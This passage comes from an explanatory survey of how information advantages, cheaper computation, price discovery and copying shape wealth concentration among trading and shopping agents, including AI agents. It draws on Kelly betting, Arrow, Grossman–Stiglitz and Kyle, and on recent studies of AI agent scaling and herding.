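The first term reflects how good the agents' signals are, and the second reflects how much they still have to learn. The third term narrows the gaps if the agents with the best signals are also the least experienced, as when a new generation has better methods but less practice. It widens the gaps if the agents with the best signals learn fastest.

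Experience shrinks the penalties. If an agent's error about its signal's accuracy halves in the first τ rounds, the error after t rounds is the initial error divided by 1 + t/τ. When all agents have equally good signals, the variance of their errors therefore falls with the square of time:

variance after t rounds = initial variance / (1 + t/τ)²

It falls to a quarter of its initial value after τ rounds and to a hundredth after 9τ. Kemp and Bettencourt conclude that the variance of growth rates falls at the same rate, but their formulas imply a faster fall. The penalty for a small error is proportional to the error squared, so the gaps in growth shrink as the inverse square of time, and their variance shrinks as the inverse fourth power.

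An agent might start out treating a 75% sensor as a 90% one and halve its error in 20 rounds. At first it would lose 0.092 nats per round. If it did not learn, an agent that judged the same sensor correctly would be four times as rich within 16 rounds, and the gap would keep growing. With learning, its losses would add up to about 1.5 nats over all time, so it would end up with a little less than a quarter of the other agent's wealth. It would then stay there, luck aside, because learning keeps the gap from widening further but does not recover earlier losses.

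The paper's simulation produced a similar result for a whole population, with an average growth rate of 4% and a standard deviation across agents of 2.6 percentage points. Learning raised average wealth and narrowed the spread of wealth. The Gini coefficient still rose, but more slowly than without learning. The spread relative to average wealth fell to about the level of a population in which all agents had grown at the same rate from the start.

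All the agents in that simulation had equally good signals, so the first term of the decomposition was zero by assumption. If one agent's sensor is 90% accurate and another's is 75% accurate, the gap of 0.237 nats per round remains even after both have learned all they can about their sensors. In an earlier version of their paper, Kemp and Bettencourt state that the variance disappears only if every agent's signal has the same statistical properties and every agent has had time to learn. A permanent difference in the ability to explore is a difference in signals, so experience alone will not remove it.

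### Turnover, new saving and changing returns

The survival theorems assume a fixed set of agents and limited total wealth. Real economies grow, and people enter, save from their wages and die. Growth alone does not prevent concentration, but it can change who ends up with the wealth. Blume and Easley show that in an economy that grows fast enough, an agent with a lower survival index can take over if it is more willing to postpone spending.

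Turnover is a stronger force. Suppose that everyone starts with the same sum, that each fortune grows g percent a year faster than the sum newcomers start with, and that 2% of holders die each year, after which their fortunes break up and newcomers replace them. The richest are then those who have lived longest. The chance of surviving t years is e^(−0.02t), so the richest 1% hold 0.01^(1 − g/2) of all wealth.

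| Growth above newcomers' starting sum | Share of the richest 1% in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 3% |
| 1% a year | 10% |
| 1.33% a year | 22% |
| 1.8% a year | 63% |
| 2% a year or more | rises towards 100% |

Wealth settles into a stable distribution only if large fortunes break up faster than they outgrow the rest. The table shows that near this limit, less than half a percentage point of extra growth nearly triples the top share.

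This protection may be weaker for AI agents than for people. Shutting down a trading program doesn't break up a fortune if the owner gives the program's account to a replacement, and a company that owns such a program can exist indefinitely.

New saving has a similar effect, since wages arrive regardless of past investment success. How long an advantage lasts also matters. If an investor earns 5 percentage points more than average every year, its wealth relative to the average grows about 148-fold in a century. If 8% of the remaining advantage disappears each year, its relative wealth grows by only about 87% in total, however long it invests.

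*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) combines these forces in an agent-based model of 2,000 households over 600 periods, during which the share of tasks done by machines rises from 50% to about 95%. Households earn different returns on their wealth, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in the main case, and 92% of a household's advantage carries over from one period to the next. Each period, newcomers with little wealth replace 2% of households. Wage earners save part of their income and buy shares.

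Without taxes or a government, wealth became concentrated but did not collapse into one household. How concentrated it became depended mainly on how much returns varied:

| Standard deviation of returns | Gini coefficient | Share of the richest 1% | Share of the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 7 points | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

In a separate sensitivity analysis of an economy with a wealth tax, the spread of returns had by far the largest influence on the Gini coefficient, followed by how long differences in returns lasted. Turnover had less influence within the range that Wossnig tried.

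The simulation supports the idea that differences in returns that last for a time, but not forever, produce high, stable inequality. It does not test whether better information causes those differences, because the model assigns returns to households at random. Wossnig also chose the middle setting to match measured household returns, and AI agents' returns could vary much more or much less.

An extension of the model adds a foreign company that owns the AI and collects about 13% of the country's output in fees. If nobody taxes these fees, the company reinvests them and ends up with around 70% of the country's capital. The Gini coefficient among resident households is 0.54, lower than the 0.60 when residents own the AI, because it leaves out the biggest winner, the foreign company. The 70% is an extreme case because the company can spend its fees only on assets in the country that pays them.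 Wossnig notes that trade in goods would give it another use for the money.

### Total, partial or no concentration

Differences in patience and missing contracts mostly change which agent wins. One agent can still end up with everything, even if it isn't the best informed. The factors that limit concentration are new money, turnover, changing returns, and prices that reveal what the best informed know.

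The earlier pool shows how much new money is needed. Suppose the better-informed agent gains a steady 0.237 nats per round on its rival. After each round, both owners withdraw the same fraction of their accounts, and the agents receive equal shares of new deposits that match the total withdrawn.

| Fraction replaced each round | Long-run share of the better-informed agent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
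| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 56% |

Luck would make the actual shares fluctuate around these values. A permanent advantage in exploration leads to total concentration only in the first row, where the two agents keep reinvesting the same money against each other. Any regular inflow keeps concentration partial, but the inflow has to be large relative to the gain per round to make much difference. Deposits that replace 10% of an account each month would limit concentration a lot in a market with one bet a month, but very little in one with a thousand.

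Better exploration leads to some lasting concentration unless the advantage stops earning money. In Mailath and Sandroni's model, this happens when prices reveal the signal to everyone. In Kemp and Bettencourt's model, it happens when an agent that explores only learns sooner what all the others will learn from experience, although the early learner keeps its head start.

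## Why wealthier agents buy more information

The examples so far assumed that one agent has a permanent advantage. Wealth could create one if agents spend their profits on better signals and richer agents find it worthwhile to spend more.

Wealthier agents often buy more information because it costs the same however much money they use it to invest. By Kelly's formula, a signal raises the growth rate of a large account by the same amount as that of a small one, so its value in dollars rises with the size of the account. For example, a search that costs $10,000 and adds half a percentage point to the year's return covers its cost only if the account holds at least $2 million.

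| Amount invested | Gain from the search | Gain minus cost | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500 | −$9,500 | −9.5 points |
| $2 million | $10,000 | $0 | 0 |
| $10 million | $50,000 | $40,000 | +0.40 points |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $4.99 million | +0.499 points |

The search pays only above $2 million. Far above that, extra wealth hardly matters, since the investor with $1 billion gains only a tenth of a percentage point more than the one with $10 million. A single fixed cost separates investors who can afford a search from those who can't, but the very rich would keep pulling away from the merely rich only if they also bought more information.

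### Arrow's model

In *The Demand for Information and the Distribution of Income*, Arrow (1986) showed why wealthier agents would buy more information. Wealth is more unequal than income, and the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki had recently found that people who start out richer earn higher rates of return. Arrow proposed that they earn higher returns because they buy more information. Other possible reasons were that skilled investors become rich and that the rich take more risks.

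In the model, an investor bets at fixed odds on an uncertain number. The precision of the investor's forecast is one divided by its variance. If the investor cannot buy information, final wealth is on average proportional to initial wealth, so investing does not change inequality. Final wealth is also proportional to the square root of precision, so quadrupling precision doubles final wealth.

Now let the investor buy extra precision at a constant price c per unit, much as a pollster pays for each extra interview. An investor who starts with wealth A and raises precision from h to H ends up with an amount proportional to

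(A − c(H − h)) × √H

More precision improves the bets but leaves less money to bet with. The best compromise is

H = (A/c + h)/3

so the amount of information bought rises with wealth. Final wealth is then proportional to A/c + h raised to the power 3/2. The table assumes that every investor starts with a precision of 1 and that each further unit costs $1,000.

| Initial wealth | Spent on information | Share of wealth spent | Final wealth, relative to buying none |
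|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| $5,000 | $1,000 | 20% | 1.13 |
| $20,000 | $6,000 | 30% | 1.85 |
| $200,000 | $66,000 | 33% | 5.48 |

The last investor starts with ten times as much wealth as the one before and ends with about 30 times as much. The best amount of information doesn't depend on how much investors dislike risk.

Arrow thought this effect was too strong to be realistic. For large fortunes, the formula implies that someone with 100 times as much to invest earns ten times the return, but Yitzhaki's data showed no such difference. Arrow suggested that the effect might be weaker in practice because richer people's time is worth more, which makes information more expensive for them, or because information can remove only part of the uncertainty. The first explanation is weaker for AI agents, because an hour of computing costs the same whoever owns the agent. The odds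 in the model also stay fixed however much anyone bets, but no real market offers fixed odds to a very large investor.

Making information cheaper for everyone increases inequality in this model. If the price per unit falls from $1,000 to $100, an investor who starts with $2,000 and one who starts with $20,000 both end up richer, but the ratio between their final wealth rises from 18.5 to 29.6.

### When a little information is worth nothing

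In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found that the first small amount of information can have no marginal value, which is another obstacle for agents with small budgets. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) explains that this requires the signal to become informative gradually and the agent's best action to change gradually with it. A faint signal then justifies only a slight change of action, and that change helps only slightly more often than it hurts, so the gain is the product of two small numbers.

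Kelly's coin bet meets these conditions. With a sensor that is right 51% of the time, the bet wins 2 percentage points more often than it loses, the best stake is 2% of wealth, and the growth rate is 0.0002 per bet. The growth rate is four times as high with a 52% sensor and 100 times as high with a 60% sensor.

Suppose each percentage point of accuracy above 50% costs $1 per bet. An agent with $1,000 that buys one point typically loses about 80 cents per bet. If it buys five points it breaks even, and if it buys ten it gains about $10. An agent with $100 cannot gain at any level of accuracy. Even a perfect sensor would cost it $50 and double the remaining $50, leaving it with the $100 it started with.

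Chade and Schlee note that under these conditions agents don't buy small quantities of information, and demand jumps once the price falls far enough. Agents also tend to specialise in producing information. An agent with a small budget would do better to pay for one thorough search than for weak evidence about many things.

The main exception is when two options are tied. A gambler who must bet $100 on one of two evenly matched teams gains $2 on average from the 51% sensor, because any hint is enough to decide between them. A shopping agent that has narrowed its choice to two similar laptops is in the same position.

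The result also depends on how we measure the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the agent's beliefs move on average, as mutual information does, and assumes that the agent picks the most useful information of each size. The first unit then always has some value, and later units never add more than earlier ones. For Kelly's gambler, each nat adds the same amount to the growth rate. Small agents are therefore at a greater disadvantage when sellers charge by accuracy than when they charge by the nat. Buying independent clues one at a time is often closer to paying by the nat, although Chade and Schlee construct a case in which returns increase even when information is measured by the number of observations.

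A little information can even harm an agent that reads too much into it. *FutureSim* (2026) replays past news to AI agents and has them forecast what happens next. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored far below a simple baseline when it could make only one search, and it needed repeated searches to produce well-calibrated probabilities.

### Information that only its owner can use

Arrow's investor buys information once, while *Information and Inequality* (Lei 2019) models people who can buy it throughout their lives. Everyone starts with the same wealth and has a private investment project. All the projects have the same average return, but nobody knows what it is. People learn about it from their own results and can pay for an extra signal.

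At first, luck alone makes some people richer. They buy more information, which makes them more certain of the average return. They therefore put a larger share of their wealth into their own projects, which earn more than the safe alternative, and the profits pay for still more information. Information about one person's project is useless to everyone else, so the rich do not gain at the expense of the poor.

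Lei fitted the model to the United States in 1981, when the richest 1% held 24.4% of all wealth, and estimated from hedge fund fees that information had since become about 11 times cheaper. In the model, this drop in price eventually raises their share to 32.7%. The actual share in 2014 was 37.2%, so cheaper information could account for about two-thirds of the increase. When Lei instead gave everyone the same amount of information at the lower price, the top 1%'s share rose to only 25.1%. Nearly all of the increase in the model therefore came from richer people buying more information than others.

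The estimate of two-thirds is fragile. It uses hedge fund fees as the price of information and leaves out taxes, inheritance and differences in wages. The model explains the whole increase only if the price of information falls by a factor of 24, and the median household would then spend about 40% of its income on information. That version is also very sensitive to the average return on projects. With a return of 8% instead of 11%, the top share rises by 1.2 percentage points instead of 12.8.

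Lei's model suits an AI agent that sets prices in its owner's shop, where much of what it learns is useless to anyone else. It doesn't suit agents that trade the same shares. Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens cover that case in a related model, in which less sophisticated investors retreat from some assets.

Agents may also compete for the information itself if the supply is limited. Suppose a data firm auctions the exclusive use of a dataset that adds half a percentage point to returns. An investor with $100 million would pay up to $500,000 for it, and one with $40 million up to $200,000. The richer investor wins at just over $200,000 and keeps almost $300,000 of the gain. But if both investors have $100 million, they bid the price up to $500,000 and the data firm takes the whole gain. The winner's profit therefore depends on how much richer it is than the next bidder.

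### Sharing the cost

Small investors can share a fixed cost by pooling their money. If 2,000 people each put $10,000 into a fund, it has $20 million to invest. The $10,000 search then costs each person $5 and earns them $50. Lei favours pooling the risks of private projects, but warns that this could increase inequality if joining a pool has a fixed cost that only the wealthy find worth paying.

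*Who Benefits from Financial Innovation?* (Mihet, 2020) models investors who pay a fixed sum to enter the stock market and another to find a skilled fund manager. Funds can spread the cost of research over many clients, so no individual does research alone. The poorest people stay out of the market, those in the middle buy shares without special information, and the richest pay to find an informed fund.

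Technology can lower each of these costs, with different effects:

- Cheaper entry brings in more small investors and reduces inequality.
- Cheaper research leads funds to learn more and charge less, so more money flows into them. Informed buyers drive up share prices, which lowers the return for uninformed investors. The poorest of them leave the market and lose the higher average return on shares.
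- Cheaper searches for good managers also drive out uninformed investors. If managers can enter the business freely, fewer of them survive, and those that do manage more money.

Mihet argues that cheaper entry had the larger effect in the United States until about 2001, when the proportion of households owning stocks was rising, and that cheaper information has had the larger effect since. Stock ownership later fell, which fits this interpretation, but two stock market crashes in the same decade could also have driven small investors away. The model covers a single period, and Mihet makes no claim about whether people are better or worse off overall.

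Firms such as Robinhood offer agents that make trading easier for beginners and research cheaper for customers who already trade a lot. According to Mihet's argument, beginners benefit only as long as the first effect is stronger than the second.

Renting an AI model is another way to share costs. The developer spreads the cost of training over millions of customers, so a person with $1,000 can use the same model as a bank. Agents can also hire one another. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for AI agents, the Gini coefficient of wealth was 0.33 when agents could buy work from each other and 0.42 when each did all its own work. The market was far from perfect, since buyers struggled to judge work of middling quality.

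Agents that use the same model can still gather different amounts of information, because their owners pay for what they use. A wealthier owner can pay for the model to reason for longer or search more sources, or for many copies to run at once. How much this helps depends on how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish.

### What more reasoning and searching buy

More reasoning can be very profitable. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had language models run a simulated business for about 79 rounds. Each model competed with three simple pricing programs, choosing products and prices for 24 customers whose preferences it did not know. The table shows average total profit by amount of reasoning.

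| Model | No reasoning | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $266 | $821 | $1,936 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | $941 | $1,705 | $2,693 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | $1,222 | – | $1,492 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | $2,570 | – | $2,976 |

With high effort, GPT-5.4 won 76% of sales instead of 36% and earned more than three times as much on each one. Opus 4.6 gained much less from extra effort, but at medium effort it earned nearly as much as GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. Choosing the right model can therefore matter as much as paying for more reasoning. A standard statistical method that learns by trial and error, without a language model, made $1,426, more than GPT-5.4 made at medium effort.

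Whether the extra reasoning is worth its price depends on the size of the business, as with the $10,000 search. A merchant that earns ten times as much on each sale would gain about ten times as much from the same reasoning.

Larger search budgets have had mixed results. In *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well agents judge scientific ideas, most models improved a lot when their limit rose from 15 to 50 messages for gathering evidence, although OpenAI's tended to level off early. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) let a Qwen3 model use its search tools 50 times instead of 15, but the model made few extra searches and its results sometimes got worse. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) also found that web-search agents soon stopped improving as their budgets grew, but that they improved further when kept informed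 of how much budget they had left.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger budgets, of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per session. All four agents kept finding better solutions to the programming and machine-learning problems they were given. At first they often improved faster than they would have by repeatedly starting over and keeping the best attempt, but by the largest budgets they improved more slowly than that. The best human programmers kept improving for days on some of the same kinds of problems and overtook the agents, so the slowdown comes from how current agents work, and better agents might avoid it.

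### What more agents buy

An owner can also run many agents in parallel. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, did this for 12 tasks, including mathematical proofs and faster computer code, in which a program scores every attempt and only the best one counts. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores on average about

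μ + σ√(2 log N)

This grows very slowly. Going from 10 agents to 100 adds almost one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.7. In the experiments, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement from about 100 agents, and 50 agents achieved 81% to 100%.

Better organisation delays the flattening. Wang and colleagues also tried teams of ten agents that shared their notes. With ten agents in total, a team scored 10% higher on average than the best of ten separate agents. With 100 agents, ten such teams scored 27% higher than the best of 100 separate agents, so owners with large budgets gained more from teamwork. But a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

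Investors can seldom pick the best of 100 forecasts in this way, because they can't tell which is best until the outcome is known. They can average the forecasts instead, but the benefit of each extra forecast shrinks even sooner. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the error fell sharply as the number of independent forecasts rose from one to five, but only modestly from five to 15. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten forecasts from GPT-5.1, which reduced the mean squared error by 6.6%.

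Averaging reduces error only up to a point because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten copies removes 18% of the variance of the error, and averaging a million removes 20%. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) attributes the early flattening of gains from added agents to such overlap and finds that varied agents keep adding information for longer. A rich owner can therefore gain more by paying for different models and sources than by running more copies of the same agent.

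### When computation gets cheaper

As the price of a search falls, agents need less wealth to make it worth buying. If the $10,000 search drops to $1,000, it becomes worthwhile for an agent with $200,000 to invest, rather than $2 million. In Arrow's and Lei's models, cheaper information still widens the gap between rich and poor, because the rich keep finding more information worth buying. The gap can narrow if the returns to information flatten as quickly as they do for agents run in parallel.

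Suppose one owner has $10,000 and another has $10 million, and each spends 0.1% of their wealth on agents that attempt the same task. At $1 per attempt, they can afford 10 and 10,000 attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the richer owner's best attempt is on average 2.3 standard deviations better. At one cent per attempt, they can afford 1,000 and 1 million, and the difference falls to 1.6. In markets, the value of extra computation may also fall as rivals buy more of it. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) reports a 44% drop in this value in a simulated market where prices revealed part of the rivals' analysis.

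However, a smaller difference in quality doesn't help the poorer owner if only the best attempt earns anything, as when agents race to find the same mispriced share. Liu and colleagues prove that if all attempts are independent and equally promising, an agent's chance of having the best one depends only on the ratio of its attempts to its rival's. An agent that makes ten times as many attempts as its rival has a 10 in 11 chance of winning. The owner with $10 million makes 1,000 times as many attempts as the other and would win 99.9% of such races at either price.

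## How prices, rivals and copying reduce an information advantage

An agent that pays for information cannot keep all of the benefit. Its trades move prices, which other agents can read for free. Rivals can buy the same information, and agents that see its trades can copy them.

### Why the gain falls as more agents become informed

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market for one risky asset. The asset's return has two parts, one that any trader can observe by paying a fixed cost and one that nobody can foresee. Traders who pay buy more when the observable part is high, which pushes up the price. The others try to infer from the price what the informed traders saw. They can't do this exactly because the asset's supply also varies at random, so a high price may only mean that little was for sale.

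As more traders pay for information, the gain from having it falls for two reasons. Prices reveal more of the information, so uninformed traders make fewer mistakes. Each informed trader also has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders stop buying information when the gain only just covers the cost, which leaves informed and uninformed traders equally well off.

Without the random supply, the market would have no stable outcome. The price would reveal everything the informed traders knew, so each of them would do better to stop paying for information and read it from the price. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and paying would be worthwhile again. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to obtain.

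In their formulas, the advantage that remains is the information the signal provides beyond what the price reveals. Measured in nats, it equals the signal's cost multiplied by the traders' risk aversion. The randomness of supply doesn't affect this amount, because more randomness attracts just enough extra informed traders to cancel its effect.

For an investor who follows Kelly's rule, cost times risk aversion roughly corresponds to cost divided by wealth. A $10,000 search is therefore worth buying for a $100,000 account only if it adds at least about 0.1 nats to what prices already reveal. For a $10 million account, 0.001 nats is enough. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that all traders are alike, but if large and small accounts trade in the same market, the large ones could use up so much of the advantage that the search would not be worthwhile for the small ones.

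### Unequal costs and lasting profits

Suppose, for example, that each informed agent gains 10 − n from its information when n agents are informed. If information costs every agent 5, five agents buy it. Each gains 5 and pays 5, so none of them profits. A sixth agent wouldn't buy it, because it would pay 5 and gain only 4.

Now suppose the first agent can get the information for 1, the second for 2, the third for 3, and so on. Five agents still buy it and each still gains 5, but the first agent keeps 4 after paying for the information. The profit an informed agent keeps after this payment is called an information rent. The table shows other cases.

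| Cost of information | Agents that buy | Gain of each | Rent of the cheapest searcher | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for everyone | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 for everyone | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 and so on | 5 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on | 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 for one agent, 5 for the rest | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Lasting rents come from differences in what agents pay for information, because being well informed earns nothing extra if others can become equally well informed at the same price. In the last row, five agents have the same information, but the one whose search costs less takes the entire profit. An agent that checks a thousand sources profits in this way only if it can check them at a lower cost than the rivals for whom checking them is barely worthwhile.

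Halving everyone's costs, as in the fourth row, reduces the leader's rent from 4 to 3.5 and its share of all rents from 40% to 26%. Cheaper information increased inequality in Arrow's model, where the odds stayed the same however many investors were informed. Here it brings in another competitor. Which result applies to AI agents depends on whether they profit from the same opportunities.

Information can cost some agents more than others even if they all pay the same price for computing. A bank learns from its own customers' payments at almost no extra cost, while an outsider would have to buy similar data or do without it.

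### One informed trader or several

The example assumes that the gain falls. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, derives the profit of an insider who alone knows what a share will be worth. Other people trade at random. Market makers, the dealers who set the price and fill everyone's orders, see only the total, so they can't tell which orders come from the insider.

Suppose the share's value has a standard deviation of $10 around an average of $100, and the random traders' net order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. If the share is really worth $110, the insider's best order is 1,000 shares. This raises the price to $105 on average, for an expected profit of $5,000. A larger order would earn less because it would raise the price further. Over all possible values of the share, the insider's average profit is half the product of the two standard deviations, which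 is also $5,000 here.

The insider's wealth does not appear in this formula, so an insider with twice as much money would still buy 1,000 shares and earn $5,000. Kelly's gambler could double the profit by doubling the stake because the bet didn't change the odds. An agent whose orders move prices eventually has more money than it can profitably use on its best opportunities, and its profits then stop compounding. It needs new markets or new information to keep growing at the same rate.

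Kyle's calculation extends to several traders who have the same information and each trade once, at the same time. The table uses the same share and the same random orders.

| Traders who know the value | Uncertainty removed by the price | Profit of each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $2,357 | $4,714 |
| 5 | 83% | $745 | $3,727 |
| 10 | 91% | $287 | $2,875 |
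| 100 | 99% | $10 | $990 |

A single rival barely reduces the total profit but halves the first trader's share. With ten traders, each earns about 6% of what a lone insider would.

If trading continues for longer, the number of informed traders also affects how fast prices reveal their information. Kyle's lone insider spreads out its orders, so the price reflects the information gradually, and fully only at the end. When several traders have the same information, any that waits leaves the profit to the others. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, show that such traders compete so aggressively that prices reveal most of the information very quickly, or immediately if trading is continuous.

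Real traders appear to be slower than that. The US Securities and Exchange Commission once sent company filings to a small group of investors shortly before publishing them. Jackson, Jiang and Mitts, in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, found that share prices took minutes rather than seconds to reflect the information these investors traded on. The speed depended more on the delay the investors could expect before publication than on the actual delay. This suggests that they paced their trades to fit the time they thought they had, as Kyle's insider does.

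Information gives an advantage for longer when only one trader has it. *Strategic Trading with Asymmetrically Informed Traders and Long-Lived Information* models two informed traders, one of whom knows everything the other knows and more. At first, the better-informed trader trades less on the information that only it has.

An information advantage may also survive because potential rivals expect to lose and decide not to compete. Fishman and Hagerty (1992), in *Insider trading and the efficiency of stock prices*, argue that a better-informed insider can deter others from gathering information, which leaves the market less competitive.

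Prices can even reveal things that no single trader knows. *Statistical mechanics of asset markets with private information* (Berg, Marsili and colleagues, 2001) models a market in which each trader gets a different clue about which of many possible states the world is in. Prices become accurate quite suddenly once there are enough traders relative to the number of states, but only if traders ignore their own effect on the price. If they account for it, prices can stay inaccurate even in a very large market. Agents sophisticated enough to do this could therefore slow the loss of an information advantage.

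### When more information makes an agent worse off

When traders are either informed or uninformed, the informed normally do at least as well as the uninformed, before subtracting the cost of their information. But if there are several levels of information, traders in the middle can do worse than the least informed.

Huber, in *"J"-shaped returns to timing advantage in access to information*, ran 16 laboratory markets in 2005 and 2006 with 260 students. The students were split into five information levels, and each level received the same news one period later than the level above. All the information was free and correct. The best informed earned more than the market average, the worst informed earned close to it, and the second and third levels from the bottom earned less. These differences appeared in all three versions of the experiment, but the statistical evidence is modest because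 each version had only five or six markets.

Huber's tentative explanation is that old news is sometimes right by accident. The price in these markets tended to be near the middle of the five estimates. The table shows two cases in which each trader believes its latest news and the share is now worth $14. In one, the value has risen by $1 each period, and in the other it fell from $14 to $10 and then recovered.

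| Age of the trader's news | Estimate after a steady rise | Action at $12 | Estimate after a fall and recovery | Action at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $14 | buys | $14 | buys |
| 1 period | $13 | buys | $12 | none |
| 2 periods | $12 | none | $10 | sells |
| 3 periods | $11 | sells | $12 | none |
| 4 periods | $10 | sells | $14 | buys |

After a steady rise, the traders with the oldest news sell too cheaply. After the fall and recovery, the worst-informed trader buys at $12 alongside the best-informed one, and the moderately informed trader sells to them at a loss. The worst-informed traders therefore do well only if values change direction often enough.

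The explanation also requires traders to act on their information without considering whether the other party knows more. The students knew how information was distributed, yet all five groups traded about equally often. By strict logic, the least informed group should have refused to trade with anyone better informed, then the next group should have done the same, until only the best informed were left.

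Tóth and Scalas (2007), in *The value of information in financial markets*, reproduced the pattern in a simulation with ten agents. One agent traded at random, and the other nine could see between one and nine periods of future dividends. The simulation ran 10,000 times for 30 periods each. Agents that could see one to five periods ahead did worse than the random trader, which earned almost exactly the market return, and only the best-informed agents beat the market.

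This result is partly arithmetic. Gains and losses measured against the market average sum to zero, so if the best-informed agents gain and the random trader breaks even, agents in the middle must lose.

The rest depends on the trading rules. An informed agent in the simulation bought whenever the price was below its own estimate and never considered that the seller might know more. The random trader chose at random whether to buy or sell, but it set its orders around the price of the last trade, which reflected the other agents' information. So the comparison is partly between agents that ignore the information in the price and one that uses it.

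Results change when agents can adapt. Tóth and Scalas let agents that fell behind the market switch between using their information and following price trends. In a market with three agents, the best informed mostly kept using its information while the other two kept switching. Huber notes that in earlier work where traders could learn and change strategy, middling information was useless rather than harmful.

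The evidence from people is also weaker than the evidence from the simulation. *The value of information in a multi-agent market model* (Tóth, Scalas and colleagues, 2007) describes seven sessions with nine human traders at nine levels of information. Only four of the 36 comparisons between levels showed a statistically significant difference (at 5%), all between the two best-informed levels and two levels in the middle.

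An agent's owner can avoid this kind of loss by buying a fund that holds the whole market. If many owners of moderately informed agents did this, the best-informed agents would also earn less, because they would lose the trading partners they profit from most.

### What copying spreads

Copying can spread a discovery before prices change. If one shopping agent finds a reliable seller and a thousand others copy its choice, they all benefit from a single search. The first agent loses nothing unless the seller runs out or raises the price. A trading agent, however, pays more if others copy it before it has finished buying, because their orders raise the price.

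Copying also has a drawback, because agents that only copy add no information of their own. Suppose two equally good products have sold one unit each, and every new buyer picks a past sale at random and buys the same product. The first product's market share eventually settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so early luck alone can give one product nearly the whole market.

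*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested copying in 13 populations of AI agents, each running on a different language model. The agents chose among 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which ones to recommend. In some groups the agents could also see how many recommendations each song already had. In others the list was also sorted by popularity. The table shows the average Gini coefficient of the songs' shares of all recommendations.

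| Models | Choices hidden | Counts shown | Counts shown, most popular first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| 5 reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| 8 other models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, copied less. In a similar 2006 experiment with people, the Gini coefficient rose by 0.153 when they saw the counts and by 0.311 when the list was also sorted. The increases were smaller than these for the reasoning models and larger for the other models. The comparison is loose because the people listened to songs, while the agents only read the lyrics of different songs.

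The winning songs often differed from the ones that agents preferred when choosing alone. With sorted lists, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did in all 13 populations. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, later popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with the early recommendations and 0.118 with independent appeal. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the correlations were much closer, at 0.889 and 0.815.

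In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices followed the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones did. The AI agents showed no such trend on average when lists were sorted by popularity. Letting each agent examine 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding but did not remove it.

These Gini coefficients measure concentration among songs, not among agents. No agent became richer by recommending a popular song, and none had a reason to find the best one. In a real market, similar behaviour could narrow the gaps between buyers while sending most of their money to a few sellers. Shopping agents that use different models and have money at stake might copy less. More capable models copied less in this experiment.

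### Studying other traders instead of companies

Investors can also learn from other people's trades without copying them. A simple example is Robinhood's $10 subscription to data on other investors' positions. *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019) models investors who divide their effort between studying companies to predict future dividends and studying orders to identify trades unrelated to a company's value.

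An investor can use data on orders in two ways. One is to sell to people who have pushed the price too high by buying for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. The other is to subtract the effect of such trades from the price, which shows more clearly what informed traders know.

In Kyle's example, random orders hid the insider's trades. If market makers could identify the trades behind 75% of the variance in those random orders, the standard deviation of the rest would fall from 1,000 shares to 500, and the insider's average profit would fall from $5,000 to $2,500. Better analysis of orders can therefore reduce the reward for researching companies, even if no rival does the same research.

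Farboodi and Veldkamp find that investors change what they study as computing improves. At first they mostly study companies, because few trades are based on information and there is little to learn from orders. Later they turn to orders, and for a while each investor who does so makes it more worthwhile for others. In the long run, data about companies and data about orders grow in proportion. Prices become more informative throughout, even while investors do less research on companies, because more investors learn what the remaining researchers know.

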